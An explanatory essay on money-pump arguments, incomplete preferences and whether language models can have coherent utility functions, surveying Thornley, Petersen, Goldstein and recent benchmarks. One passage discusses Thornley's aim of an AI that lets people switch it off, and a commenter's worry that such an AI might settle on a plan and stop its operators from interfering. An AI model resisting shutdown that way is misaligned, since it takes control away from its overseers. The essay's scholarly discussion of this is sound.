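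Such a committee cannot have cyclic preferences. Each trade around a cycle would have to make at least one member better off and nobody worse off, so after a full cycle some member would have to prefer the original option to itself, which is impossible. Majority voting can produce cycles, as it did with Condorcet's voters. If May's three standards for choosing a partner were committee members, each with a veto, there would be no cycle, but none of the three partners would rank above another.

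Wentworth had financial markets in mind. Traders agree only to deals that suit them, and nobody can easily drain a market of money by leading it through a cycle of trades. Yet a market has no utility function, because what it will buy and sell depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, which depends on past trades. He guessed that people may be similar, with many parts that negotiate over what to do. A commenter on the post replied that this sounds like a substantial theory of the mind, whereas the mathematics requires only that someone's preferences have gaps and no cycles. The criticism is fair, because Helen's two members are only a way of writing down her preferences.

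### A pump for gaps

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for gaps in 1997. Helen has the accountant's job, A. She can swap it for B, and then swap B for A−. Neither swap goes against her preferences, so she might make both. She would then have A− when she could have kept A.

But Helen doesn't have to make both swaps. Her preferences only permit her to lose a dollar, whereas Mr. S.'s preferences required him to pay in the upfront pump for cycles. *Money-Pump Arguments* includes an attempt to show that a loss like Helen's can be required too.

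Gustafsson argues that Helen's mistake was the first swap, of A for B. By the time she chooses between B and A−, she can no longer have A, so he regards the loss of A as a sunk cost. Taking A− is then no worse than keeping B. The first swap, however, exposed her to a possible loss and could not lead to anything she prefers to A. He concludes that rational agents avoid such risks, even if they are sure they would choose well later.

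He then uses this caution against her. Helen again has A, and she knows that she will get up to four offers. The offers stop if she accepts one.

1. She can pay a dollar to keep A (outcome A−).
2. She can pay two dollars to keep A (outcome A−−).
3. She can swap A for B.
4. She can swap A for B and pay a dollar (outcome B−).

We work backward as before. At offer 4 she has no preference between A and B−, so she might choose either. At offer 3, refusing could leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything she prefers to B. Being cautious, she would take B. At offer 2 she expects that refusing would lead to B. She has no preference between B and A−−, so she might accept or refuse. At offer 1, refusing could leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not lead to anything she prefers to A−. So she accepts and pays a dollar, although she could have kept A for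 free by refusing all four offers.

A commenter on Thornley's work found this caution unintuitive. The only danger to Helen is her own later choices, and she can refuse every offer without going against any of her preferences. This reply works much better for Helen than it did for Mr. S., who could keep A for free only by turning down a job he preferred.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

In early 2023, Thornley argued that writers on AI safety had spent more than a decade citing coherence theorems that do not exist. He used "coherence theorem" to mean a proof that any agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. He checked the theorems these writers had cited.

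- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey derive a utility function from axioms about preferences. They contain nothing about dominated strategies.
- Cox's theorem derives probabilities from axioms about degrees of belief. It contains nothing about preferences or losses.
- The Dutch book theorems are about sure losses, but they restrict only credences. An agent can satisfy them and still have incomplete or cyclic preferences.
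- The complete class theorem comes closest. It covers policies for acting on what one observes. Such a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that give every possible circumstance a chance above zero. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

Money pumps could supply the missing argument that agents who violate the axioms lose money. Thornley pointed out that they rely on premises one can deny, and that Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, though the upfront pump for cycles does not. The case for these axioms therefore depends heavily on the pump for completeness, and Thornley proposed a rule that defeats it: never choose an option if you strictly prefer one you have already turned down.

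In Chang's pump, Helen can swap A for B. If she does, she has turned down A, so she will not then accept A− and keeps B. She gives up nothing she prefers, because she has no preference between B and A−.

For the pump with four offers, Helen also needs a forward-looking half of the rule, which Thornley added a few months later. Under this half, an agent does not settle for an option if it could go on to get one that it prefers. He called the combination the Caprice Rule because the agent can choose on a whim among the options it allows. At offer 4 Helen would keep A, because B− is worse than B, which she has already turned down. At offer 3 she can therefore take B or hold out for A. She refuses offers 1 and 2 because she prefers A to both A− and A−− and knows that she can get it. She ends up with A or B and pays nothing.

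This violates Gustafsson's principle that only the options still available should matter, because at offer 4 Helen takes into account that she turned down B. But his strongest objection to Mr. S. was that sticking to a plan would make Mr. S. act against a preference he still had. That objection doesn't apply to Helen, because she uses her plan only to choose between options when she prefers neither.

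Thornley proved that the rule never forces an agent to act against a preference if the agent's preferences are transitive and it knows all the offers in advance. Suppose the rule did. The agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because A ≻ B, which leaves C, even though B ≻ C. By transitivity A ≻ C, so B and C are both worse than A. An agent that knew the offers in advance would not have turned down A.

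### Petersen's theorem

Sami Petersen gave a more general proof in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). From the plans still open to it, the agent removes any that it ranks below another, and any that it considers exactly as good as one it has removed. It can choose freely among the rest, as long as it avoids plans that were worse than some other plan it had earlier. Petersen proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain.

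The proof covers any finite series of choices, including series with chance events. It does not require transitivity, so the agent can prefer A to B and B to C but have a gap between A and C. It does require that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contain a strict preference, which excludes Mr. S.

The theorem also requires more than reasoning backward from the last choice. Petersen shows that an agent with gaps in its preferences can still do worse than it needed to if it reasons this way but ignores what it gave up earlier. If the agent follows whichever plan now looks best, the theorem holds only when the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. This restriction is unnecessary if the agent reasons backward using Petersen's rule.

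Some critics suspected that rules like these gradually complete an agent's preferences. Once Helen has turned down A in favor of B, she will refuse to swap B for A−, which looks like a preference for B. Petersen compares this to a mule that cannot decide between a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once it sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

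Petersen has a firmer answer for agents that face choices they had not thought of. If the new choices contain no new options, the agent remains as free as before to pick among the options it found acceptable. If there are new options, some gaps in its preferences may close in practice, but not all will. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two in different groups. If its preferences are transitive, it always remains free to choose among the best options from each group.

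A commenter on the article objected that the agent chooses a plan at the start and then acts just as if it had complete preferences, so it has only completed them sooner. This matters for Thornley's intended use, an AI that lets people switch it off. If the AI has a preferential gap between being switched off and staying on, it can refuse to give up anything to make either more likely. The commenter feared that it would instead pick one at the start and then stop its operators from interfering.

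### How much of the dispute is about words

One critic of Thornley's post tried to supply the missing theorem. The critic argued that an agent with cyclic preferences would pay a penny for each trade around the cycle. If the agent has not ranked two goods, it has no reason to object to swapping them, so a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump. Adding the complete class theorem would then give a coherence theorem. Thornley replied that an agent following his rule would object to some of these swaps, and that ruling out cycles does not establish transitivity.

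The critic also asked what Thornley's example showed that a rock did not. A rock lacks coherent preferences and never follows a dominated strategy, but it hardly refutes a theorem about agents. Thornley answered that we can describe a rock as indifferent among all options, which makes its preferences complete. Helen's preferences are incomplete, and we can suppose she is as capable as we like.

Part of this dispute is over the word "theorem", since anyone can add the premises of a money pump to a representation theorem and call the result a coherence theorem. But whether an agent will swap unranked options regardless of what it has turned down affects its observable behavior. Suppose Helen trades A for B, then B for A, and then refuses to trade A for B+, which is B with an extra dollar. An agent with complete preferences could not do this, because the first two trades would show that it was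 indifferent between A and B, and it would then have to prefer B+ to A. Helen, whose preferences are incomplete, acts against none of them and ends up with nothing worse than what she turned down.

### A contract between the members

Wentworth came to doubt his committees after Nate Soares persuaded him that the members would have a reason to make deals. He and Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) with an example in which they share a pizza and each can veto a change of topping. Both like plain cheese least (a utility of 0) and sausage most (4), but they disagree about the toppings in between.

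| Utility for | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorell | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wentworth | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

In a simplified case, half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. With the vetoes, they refuse both offers, and Lorell gets 2 on average while Wentworth gets 1.5. If each gives up his veto on the change he dislikes, they have anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises Lorell's average to 2.5 and Wentworth's to 2.

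If they have mushroom only a quarter of the time, this contract lowers Lorell's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. When they sign the contract, Wentworth gives up his veto for certain, and Lorell has a one-in-three chance of giving up his. They then have anchovy three quarters of the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. Lorell's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and Wentworth's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

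Such a deal is possible when the committee prefers one option to another and has not ranked a third against either, as with Helen's gap. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps have an incentive to change themselves until a utility function fits their preferences.

They present the argument as a sketch and list several weak points. The two members might disagree about which offers are likely, and then there might be no lottery that suits both. The argument also assumes that the members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

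Thornley disputed this last point. The members lose out because each vetoes any change that is bad for him at that moment. An agent following the Caprice Rule would accept anchovy if it knew that it could then get pepperoni, so it would gain nothing from the contract. If it didn't know, it would not realize that it had missed anything and would have no reason to change. This is a good answer to the claim that agents will complete their own preferences, but designers or a training process, knowing more than the agent, might still do it for them.

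Even then, completing the preferences is not always an improvement. Suppose a short-sighted agent will face one of two situations, each with probability 1/2. In the first, choosing A means missing A+, and in the second, choosing B means missing B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing out is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 whatever p is, so a fixed preference for A or B would not help. If the first situation had probability 0.6, always choosing B would reduce the chance to 0.4, but only foresight could reduce it to zero.

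### Offers that nobody can foresee

Wentworth replied that an agent can think ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. The people with the mushroom pizza cannot tell whether anyone will offer them pepperoni later. Thornley's solution is to treat the uncertain future as a lottery. If there is an even chance that the agent will later be offered A+ for B, then trading A for B means choosing a lottery between A+ and B, and the agent can compare that lottery with A.

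The agent may have no preference between them, and another commenter objected that keeping A would then be a mistake. The lottery would have given the agent either A+ or B, and it does not consider B worse than A. So the lottery seems better than A.

Following the principle behind this objection would give cyclic preferences to an agent whose gaps were harmless, even though the principle sounds like common sense. The principle is to prefer one gamble to another whenever it turns out better in some cases and never turns out worse, counting unranked outcomes as not worse. Suppose one bet on a coin flip gives B− on heads and A+ on tails, and another bet on the same flip gives A− on heads and B+ on tails. Then B is better than the first bet because of heads, and the first bet is better than A because of tails. Likewise, A is better than the second bet because of heads, and the second bet is better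 than B because of tails, which completes the cycle.

There is no agreement on what to use instead. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two envelopes contains the accountant's contract and which contains the musician's, and the left envelope also contains a dollar. Both envelopes offer the same chances of the two jobs, so the extra dollar is a reason to prefer the left. But Helen knows that, however the coin landed, she would not prefer the contents of the left envelope to those of the right. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), Francis and Gustafsson argue that she must prefer the left envelope. If they are right, an agent can still lack a preference between the jobs but has less freedom in choosing between gambles on them.

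Thornley allows that there may be some reason to expect advanced AI to have transitive preferences, because he has become less convinced that we can assume it will know its trades in advance. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. It chooses C over A, then pays a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It ends up with A and two cents less. With foresight it would have taken A at the start, but without foresight the money pump seems to work.

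If the same agent foresaw the later offers, it would pay a penny for A at the start to avoid them, although it might choose C if A were free and there were no later offers. Thornley agrees that this looks irrational, but the strategy is not dominated, because the agent has no preference between C and A with a penny less.

His defense also has a limit unrelated to trades. Even if nothing pushes an agent to fill the gaps in its preferences, it may not resist a change that fills them. An agent that prefers A to B has a reason to protect that preference, since without it the agent might end up with B, but it has no such reason to protect a gap. Helen, for example, would choose B if she came to prefer music, and she has no objection to that now.

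### Turning a cycle into a gap

Mr. S. does have something to lose. Bales illustrates this with an AI that has the cyclic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and is designing its successor. If the successor has transitive preferences and prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C. The designer prefers C to A, so it will see this as spending money to make things worse. Bales counts this among the drawbacks of avoiding exploitation.

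He also mentions a finding that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. One explanation is that people make finer distinctions, so their preferences have more ways to conflict. If so, making an AI more intelligent could make it harder to keep consistent. (Bales is less doubtful than Thornley about the pump for completeness and suspects that it works for predicting how AI will behave.)

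Thornley's rule would save Mr. S. some money, but he would have to act against his preference for C over A. In the upfront pump, he would refuse to pay, refuse B, and then have to refuse C, because he has turned down B and likes C less. He would keep A and his cent. If the department head let him choose from all three jobs at once, the Caprice Rule would forbid all of them, because he prefers another job to each one.

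But he could give up all three preferences and leave gaps in their place. He would then not have to choose which of the three nearest rankings to adopt. Those rankings, A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B, could instead form a committee, which would leave the three jobs unranked. All three members could still prefer more money to less, so he would differ from the totally indifferent agent, which is safe from exploitation only because it cares about nothing.

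He could also give up less by replacing only his preference for C over A with a gap. Petersen's theorem would then apply to him, provided that he followed the rule. He would keep A in the upfront pump without paying, and he could still take C whenever the department head offered him a simple choice between A and C. But he could equally well replace his preference for A over B, or for B over C, and the cycle gives him no basis for choosing among the three.

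## A proof that next-word predictors cannot be fully coherent, 2024

Mr. S. can replace his cycle with a ranking or a gap because nothing prevents him from changing his preferences. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2024) argues that language models such as ChatGPT cannot do this, because the way they choose words guarantees that their preferences and credences will conflict. If he is right, no losses could make such a model maximize expected utility, and neither could more computing power or training data.

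### From probabilities to words

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing, adjusting it after each prediction so that it gives the actual next word a higher probability. In Goldstein's example, the text is "long explanations of AI are", and the model gives "dull" a probability of 0.4, "fascinating" 0.3 and "irrelevant" 0.3.

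Under greedy selection, the program always outputs the most likely word, which here is "dull". Chatbots usually sample instead, which means they pick at random but favor more likely words. The program then adds the chosen word to the text, and the model predicts the next one.

Goldstein assumes that an ideally rational model would be semantically coherent, meaning that its probabilities for different answers would follow from what the sentences mean. For example, it would give "yes" in reply to "is A true?" the same probability as "no" in reply to "is A not true?". Real models fall short of this. Some models trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" did not produce her name when asked who the first woman in space was.

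Even a semantically coherent model can give contradictory answers. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and the model's probability of answering yes is 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". Under greedy selection, it answers no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B". Some philosophers think people may reasonably talk like this, because asserting something only means it is your best guess. Goldstein therefore puts more weight on cases in which the model's answers are choices.

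### A cycle made of consistent rankings

Suppose someone asks the model to choose between each pair of the actions A, B and C, with each pair in a separate conversation. The model's probabilities reflect uncertainty among four rankings.

| Ranking | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
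| C ≻ B ≻ A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| Likeliest answer | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

Under greedy selection, the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Each ranking is consistent, but the choices form a cycle, as the majority votes of Condorcet's voters did. If the model will also pay a small amount for each swap, a trader can move it from A to C, then to B and back to A, leaving it with the same item and less money. The model cannot predict these trades because each offer arrives in a new conversation.

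An expected-utility maximizer with the same uncertainty would give each action a single number. If it scores first place as 2, second place as 1 and last place as 0, A averages 0.4 · 2 + 0.2 · 1 = 1. B and C also average 1, so it would be indifferent among the three. With other scores it might prefer one of them, but its preferences could never form a cycle.

If the model samples its answers, they form a cycle in one direction or the other with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28. Goldstein considers sampling worse than greedy selection, since the model becomes exploitable as soon as it gives any probability to two different rankings. It can indeed choose A over B today and B over A tomorrow. But his claim that any two rankings can also produce a cycle of three is not quite true, because a model that samples from A ≻ B ≻ C and B ≻ A ≻ C always chooses both A and B over C.

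### Forty dollars, whatever happens

The betting example is similar. The model plays a casino game in which it names a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if some statement is true, and it must be willing to buy or sell at that price. The statements A and B again cannot both be true. The model spreads its probability over three hypotheses about how likely A and B each are.

| Hypothesis | Probability of hypothesis | A | B | A or B |
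|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

P1 is the likeliest hypothesis, so it determines the model's prices for A and for B. But P2 and P3 agree about "A or B" and together outweigh P1, so they determine its price. The model therefore buys a ticket on A for $30 and a ticket on B for $40, and sells a ticket on "A or B" for $30. If A or B is true, it collects $100 on one ticket and pays out $100 on the ticket it sold. If neither is true, no ticket pays anything. Either way it loses $40 on total stakes of $300, or about 0.13 per unit staked, which is somewhat more than Ann lost with her two credences of 0.6 about rain.

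A person unsure which hypothesis was right could take the weighted average of all three. Her credences would be 21% in A and 25% in B, which add up to her 46% in "A or B". A weighted average of coherent credences is always coherent. But the most likely answers to different questions can come from different hypotheses, and those answers may be incoherent together.

Goldstein concludes that finding the most likely continuation of a text and finding the best action are structurally different tasks, and that a system built for the first cannot do the second coherently.

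### How much uncertainty does the proof need?

The examples depend on how the probabilities are spread. Goldstein notes that his betting example requires the most likely hypothesis to have a probability below one half. Similarly, if one ranking has more than half of the probability, it determines every greedy choice, so the choices are coherent.

If every ranking has a probability below one half, a cycle is possible but not certain. Suppose a model gives A ≻ B ≻ C a probability of 0.3, A ≻ C ≻ B and B ≻ A ≻ C 0.2 each, and the other three rankings 0.1 each. It would choose A over B and B over C with probability 0.6, and A over C with probability 0.7, so its greedy choices are consistent. Goldstein therefore overstates the case when he writes that a semantically coherent model only needs to spread its probability over enough rankings to produce a cycle. It also matters how the probability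 is divided among the rankings. Still, a model can face an enormous number of options, and it would be surprising if none of them produced a cycle.

So "never" is believable if it means no such model will be coherent about everything, but the proof does not show how common the conflicts are. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found that ten Llama models generally made transitive choices. The exceptions all had extra training for chat or for following instructions, so none of them were among the purest next-word predictors, the models without that training.

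Goldstein gives two reasons to expect a next-word predictor to be uncertain. People write different things about what is likely or preferable, so a good predictor has to spread its probability over several possible words. Developers also penalize extreme predictions during training, to keep a model from fitting its training text too closely. But a good predictor can be almost certain of the next word when the earlier text determines it, as in "seven times eight is".

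Forecasts may often be like this too. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B each of their questions about stock returns five times, in separate sessions. It gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Its forecasts were still somewhat incoherent, and averaging the five answers reduced the incoherence only modestly. Averaging should have helped much more if the cause had been the one Goldstein describes. The model seems instead to have given confident answers that were inconsistent with each other, which is a failure of semantic coherence.

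### One conversation at a time

The examples also assume that the model cannot see its earlier answers. Goldstein accepts that a model could in principle be coherent within a single conversation. If the text already contains the answers 30% for A and 40% for B, a powerful model could be certain that 70% comes next.

The same is true of the cycle. Suppose the model treats each earlier answer as ruling out some of the four rankings. Once it has chosen A over B, only A ≻ B ≻ C and C ≻ A ≻ B remain, and the first is twice as likely as the second. It therefore chooses B over C, which leaves only A ≻ B ≻ C, so it must choose A over C. But if the first question is about C and A, it chooses C, which rules out A ≻ B ≻ C. The model ends up with a coherent ranking either way, but which one depends on the order of the questions.

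Evidence from forecasting supports this. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about a stock's next day in one query, its incoherence fell almost to zero. They had first asked the questions separately because real questions often come from different users in unconnected sessions, which is a realistic assumption for a model that thousands of people use at once.

Goldstein suggests that each conversation may create a separate agent whose preferences disappear when the conversation ends. He compares this agent to a resolute chooser, like Mr. S. when he stuck to his plan. As with Mr. S., the agent's preferences could be coherent, or they could be cyclic but overridden by its earlier answers.

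In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein are less definite than the earlier paper. They call the instability of language models potentially the most serious threat to the idea that the models have beliefs and desires, but offer two possible replies. A model that writes poetry in one session and plays chess in another may be two agents, each with its own goal. Or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different answers. They leave the question open and ask for more research on how much a model's behavior changes with the wording of a request.

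### Credences inside the model

A model's inner states might be coherent even if its answers conflict. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) consider treating the probability that a model would say yes to a statement as its credence in that statement. On this reading, the model that denied A, denied B and affirmed "A or B" could have credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, which are coherent. Other researchers look for credences in a model's internal activity by training a second program to classify sentences as true or false from that activity.

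Goldstein replies that these states do not function as beliefs. A person's beliefs and desires together determine how attractive she finds each action, and so how she acts, whereas a word's probability leads directly to the word without any desire. He admits that this is not decisive, because a network could in principle contain beliefs and desires that control the probabilities of its words. He imagines a person trapped inside a language model who can affect the world only by setting those probabilities. Her own preferences could be coherent, but her friends outside would see her accept a Dutch book.

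This reply relies on the earlier argument, because the trapped person accepts the Dutch book only if she has to leave the model uncertain about its answers. If she could work out the average price and give it a probability of nearly 1, her friends would see coherent bets.

### Giving up semantic coherence

A model could also avoid the conflict by letting some answers determine others, as in a procedure Goldstein sketches. The model first settles its answers to primary questions, such as whether A is true and whether B is true. If it will answer "no" to both, it makes "no" the most likely answer to "A or B", even though "yes" would otherwise have had a probability of 0.8. For preferences, it could treat the choices between A and B and between B and C as primary, and always choose A over C.

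This would make the model a worse predictor of text. Most people who accept A also accept "A or B", so "yes" will be a common answer in the training data. So Goldstein expects training to favor semantic coherence, but he does not claim to have shown that a model could never learn the other procedure. He also leaves open whether the procedure would work for a whole language. His proof shows only that a model with the right kind of uncertainty cannot have both semantic coherence and coherent answers.

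Most violations of semantic coherence would not help the model. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reports that ChatGPT failed to recognize when sentences were equivalent, and that this exposed it to Dutch books. If a model puts different prices on two sentences with the same meaning, a bookie can buy a ticket from it on the cheaper sentence, sell it a ticket on the other, and profit whether the sentences are true or false.

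### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the casino game, such a model could list the three hypotheses and calculate that 0.4 · 30% + 0.3 · 10% + 0.3 · 20% is 21%. "21 dollars" is then by far the most likely continuation, so greedy selection gives the same price as an expected-utility maximizer would. A system that picks the most likely next word can therefore also compute an average if it writes out the steps, which is a serious weakness in Goldstein's argument. Writing out the steps does not guarantee coherence, though, because the model may consider different hypotheses in different conversations.

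Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, weakens another premise. Goldstein says in a footnote that this training makes no difference, because the model still turns probabilities into words. The model does still do this, but he expects those probabilities to be spread out mainly because training rewards accurate prediction of varied text. A model rewarded for good decisions does not have to match the variety of human opinion. If the rewards also follow one consistent scale, the best answers will all fit a single ranking.

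In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) summarizes some evidence on both points. Tak and colleagues found that models came much closer to satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when they reasoned for longer. Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding a model for accurate forecasts made its forecasts less exploitable, although the training did not target consistency. But Paleka and colleagues still found substantial violations in models that reasoned at length.

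A related theorem in Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) does not depend on greedy selection. It concerns a perfect predictor of text by two authors who disagree about some claim and tend to write in different styles. Suppose that 60% of the formal texts come from the author who accepts the claim, and 60% of the informal ones from the author who rejects it. The predictor will answer yes with probability 0.6 to a formal question about the claim and 0.4 to an informal one. If these are its prices, a trader can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents in informal language, sell the same ticket for 60 cents in formal language, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. The predictor is coherent within either style, and more data would not close the gap between them, because style is evidence of who is writing.

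Further training can reduce such gaps if it compares a model's answers across contexts. Dragonevskiy trained small models against a simulated trader that could profit from contradictory answers about a claim and its negation. This training cut the available profit by a factor of about a hundred, but in half of the runs the model's answers became uninformative until he added a term that rewarded calibration. Even with this term, the largest model was close to certain about most questions, so some of its coherence came from overconfidence.

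## How coherent are language models? Measurements of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure how often real language models contradict themselves, which Goldstein's proof does not show. Their answers range from almost never to most of the time, and much of the disagreement is over what counts as a contradiction.

### A utility function for 500 outcomes

The most favorable results come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each of 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

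A model may answer differently when it sees the same pair again or in the opposite order. So they put the questions in both orders, recorded how often the model chose each outcome, and fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)).

Here Φ turns 0 into 1/2 and larger numbers into probabilities closer to 1. Under this formula, a model that usually chooses x over y and y over z must also usually choose x over z, so cycles in a model's choices make the formula fit worse.

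The fitted utility functions predicted the models' other choices more accurately as the models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models' preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, whereas coin flips would produce one 25% of the time. The utility that more capable models assigned to a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, which is well above chance but leaves many choices unexplained by the utility function.

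A utility function can also fit a model's choices but conflict with the model's answers about its values. OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices that implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but when asked directly, it may answer that it does not value one country's people above another's.

One trend in these results points away from coherence over time. Hyperbolic discounting, which often describes people's choices, fitted larger models' choices between money now and money later better than it fitted smaller models'. Suppose an agent divides the value of any payment by 1 + t/10, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, which is worth $682 to it. If both payments are delayed by another five years, they are worth $143 and $183, so it prefers to wait. An agent that discounts this way at every date will plan to wait for the larger sum and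 then change its mind. The models answered questions about the future without living through it, so we can predict this reversal from their answers, but nobody observed it.

### Making an option better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) objected that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They asked whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should still prefer A if A improves.

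They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and turned each into a ladder of seven statements, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. For example, a ladder could run from a very deep recession to a very mild one. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people picked out 35 that needed revising, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged whether the order of the statements was clear. They kept 100 of the 146 ladders. Each model tested then had to choose between each statement on a ladder and each of 30 fixed comparison statements, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed half the time, for a total of 420,000 questions per model.

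Each case pairs a ladder with a comparison statement and gives seven numbers, which show how often the model chose each step of the ladder. A case passes the main test, called strict monotonicity, if the numbers never fall from one step to the next. For example, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75, 0.90 fails, because the model chose the fourth step 10 times out of 20 and the fifth only 9 times. The table gives the percentage of cases that passed for each of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues ran both with and without reasoning.

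| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

Larger models were not consistently more coherent. The middle version of GPT-5.4 did better than the largest, and Ministral 3B, a far smaller model, scored 58.2% without reasoning, about the same as the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate large ones may make the small ones more coherent. Their conclusion that reasoning matters more than size is true of GPT-5.4, but reasoning barely helped Nemotron and made GLM-4.5 worse.

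The test is strict because a model fails if it dips on any of the ladder's six steps. If dips were independent, a model that dipped on 8% of steps would pass about 61% of the time (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61). A dip also does not always create a cycle. A model that chooses the fourth statement over the comparison statement 95% of the time, and the fifth 90% of the time, still prefers both to the comparison statement. A dip creates a cycle only if the rate falls from above one half to below it, so that the model prefers the fifth statement to the fourth, the fourth to the comparison statement, and the comparison statement to the fifth.

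The models do better on two less strict measures. A curve that only rises or only falls fitted the seven numbers closely (the average R² was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit), and in 77% of cases the numbers rose significantly, in the statistical sense, from the bottom of the ladder to the top. When the models compared statements on the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. So they understood the ladders and mostly responded in the right direction. Ajayi and colleagues add that the models usually chose one side nearly every time, which suggests that some of the dips are large. However, the headline scores do not distinguish large dips from small ones.

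The test is lenient in that a flat line passes it. A model that always picked whichever option came first would choose every statement half the time and get a perfect score, though it would do badly on the direct comparisons. Flat lines may also explain some of the benefit of reasoning, because the share of significant rises fell in all three sizes of GPT-5.4 when reasoning was switched on, from 86% to 77% in the smallest.

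Scores varied widely by subject. With reasoning, the models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species but 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but there were only four ladders on the first subject and three on the second.

### Coherence by calculation

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied them more often, across different sizes and developers. (A finite set of choices cannot strictly violate continuity, as Andrews points out about axioms of that kind, so any questionnaire about it has to test something slightly different.)

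Their experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, suggest how reasoning helps. When the model could reason, it switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout became larger, so it was maximizing expected money. An agent that works out every answer with the same formula will be consistent, even if nobody trained it to be. But there is no such formula for weighing religious freedom against a recession. This fits Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning helped GPT-5.4 least on the subjects where it was least coherent.

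Even with money, the formula did not fit every choice. Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance to a bet with unknown odds and the same prize. Suppose the unknown bet is on the color of a ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls. If an agent prefers the known bet whether the unknown bet pays on red or on black, it treats each color as less than 50% likely, although one of them must be drawn. No coherent credences allow that, but some decision theorists consider this kind of caution reasonable.

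Tak and colleagues also tried to give the model emotions. Telling it to be afraid made it refuse nearly every gamble but lowered its score on the axioms only modestly. So its choices remained fairly coherent within each mood but were inconsistent across moods. A trader could sell such a model a gamble in a calm conversation, then charge it to take the gamble back in a fearful one.

### The order of the options

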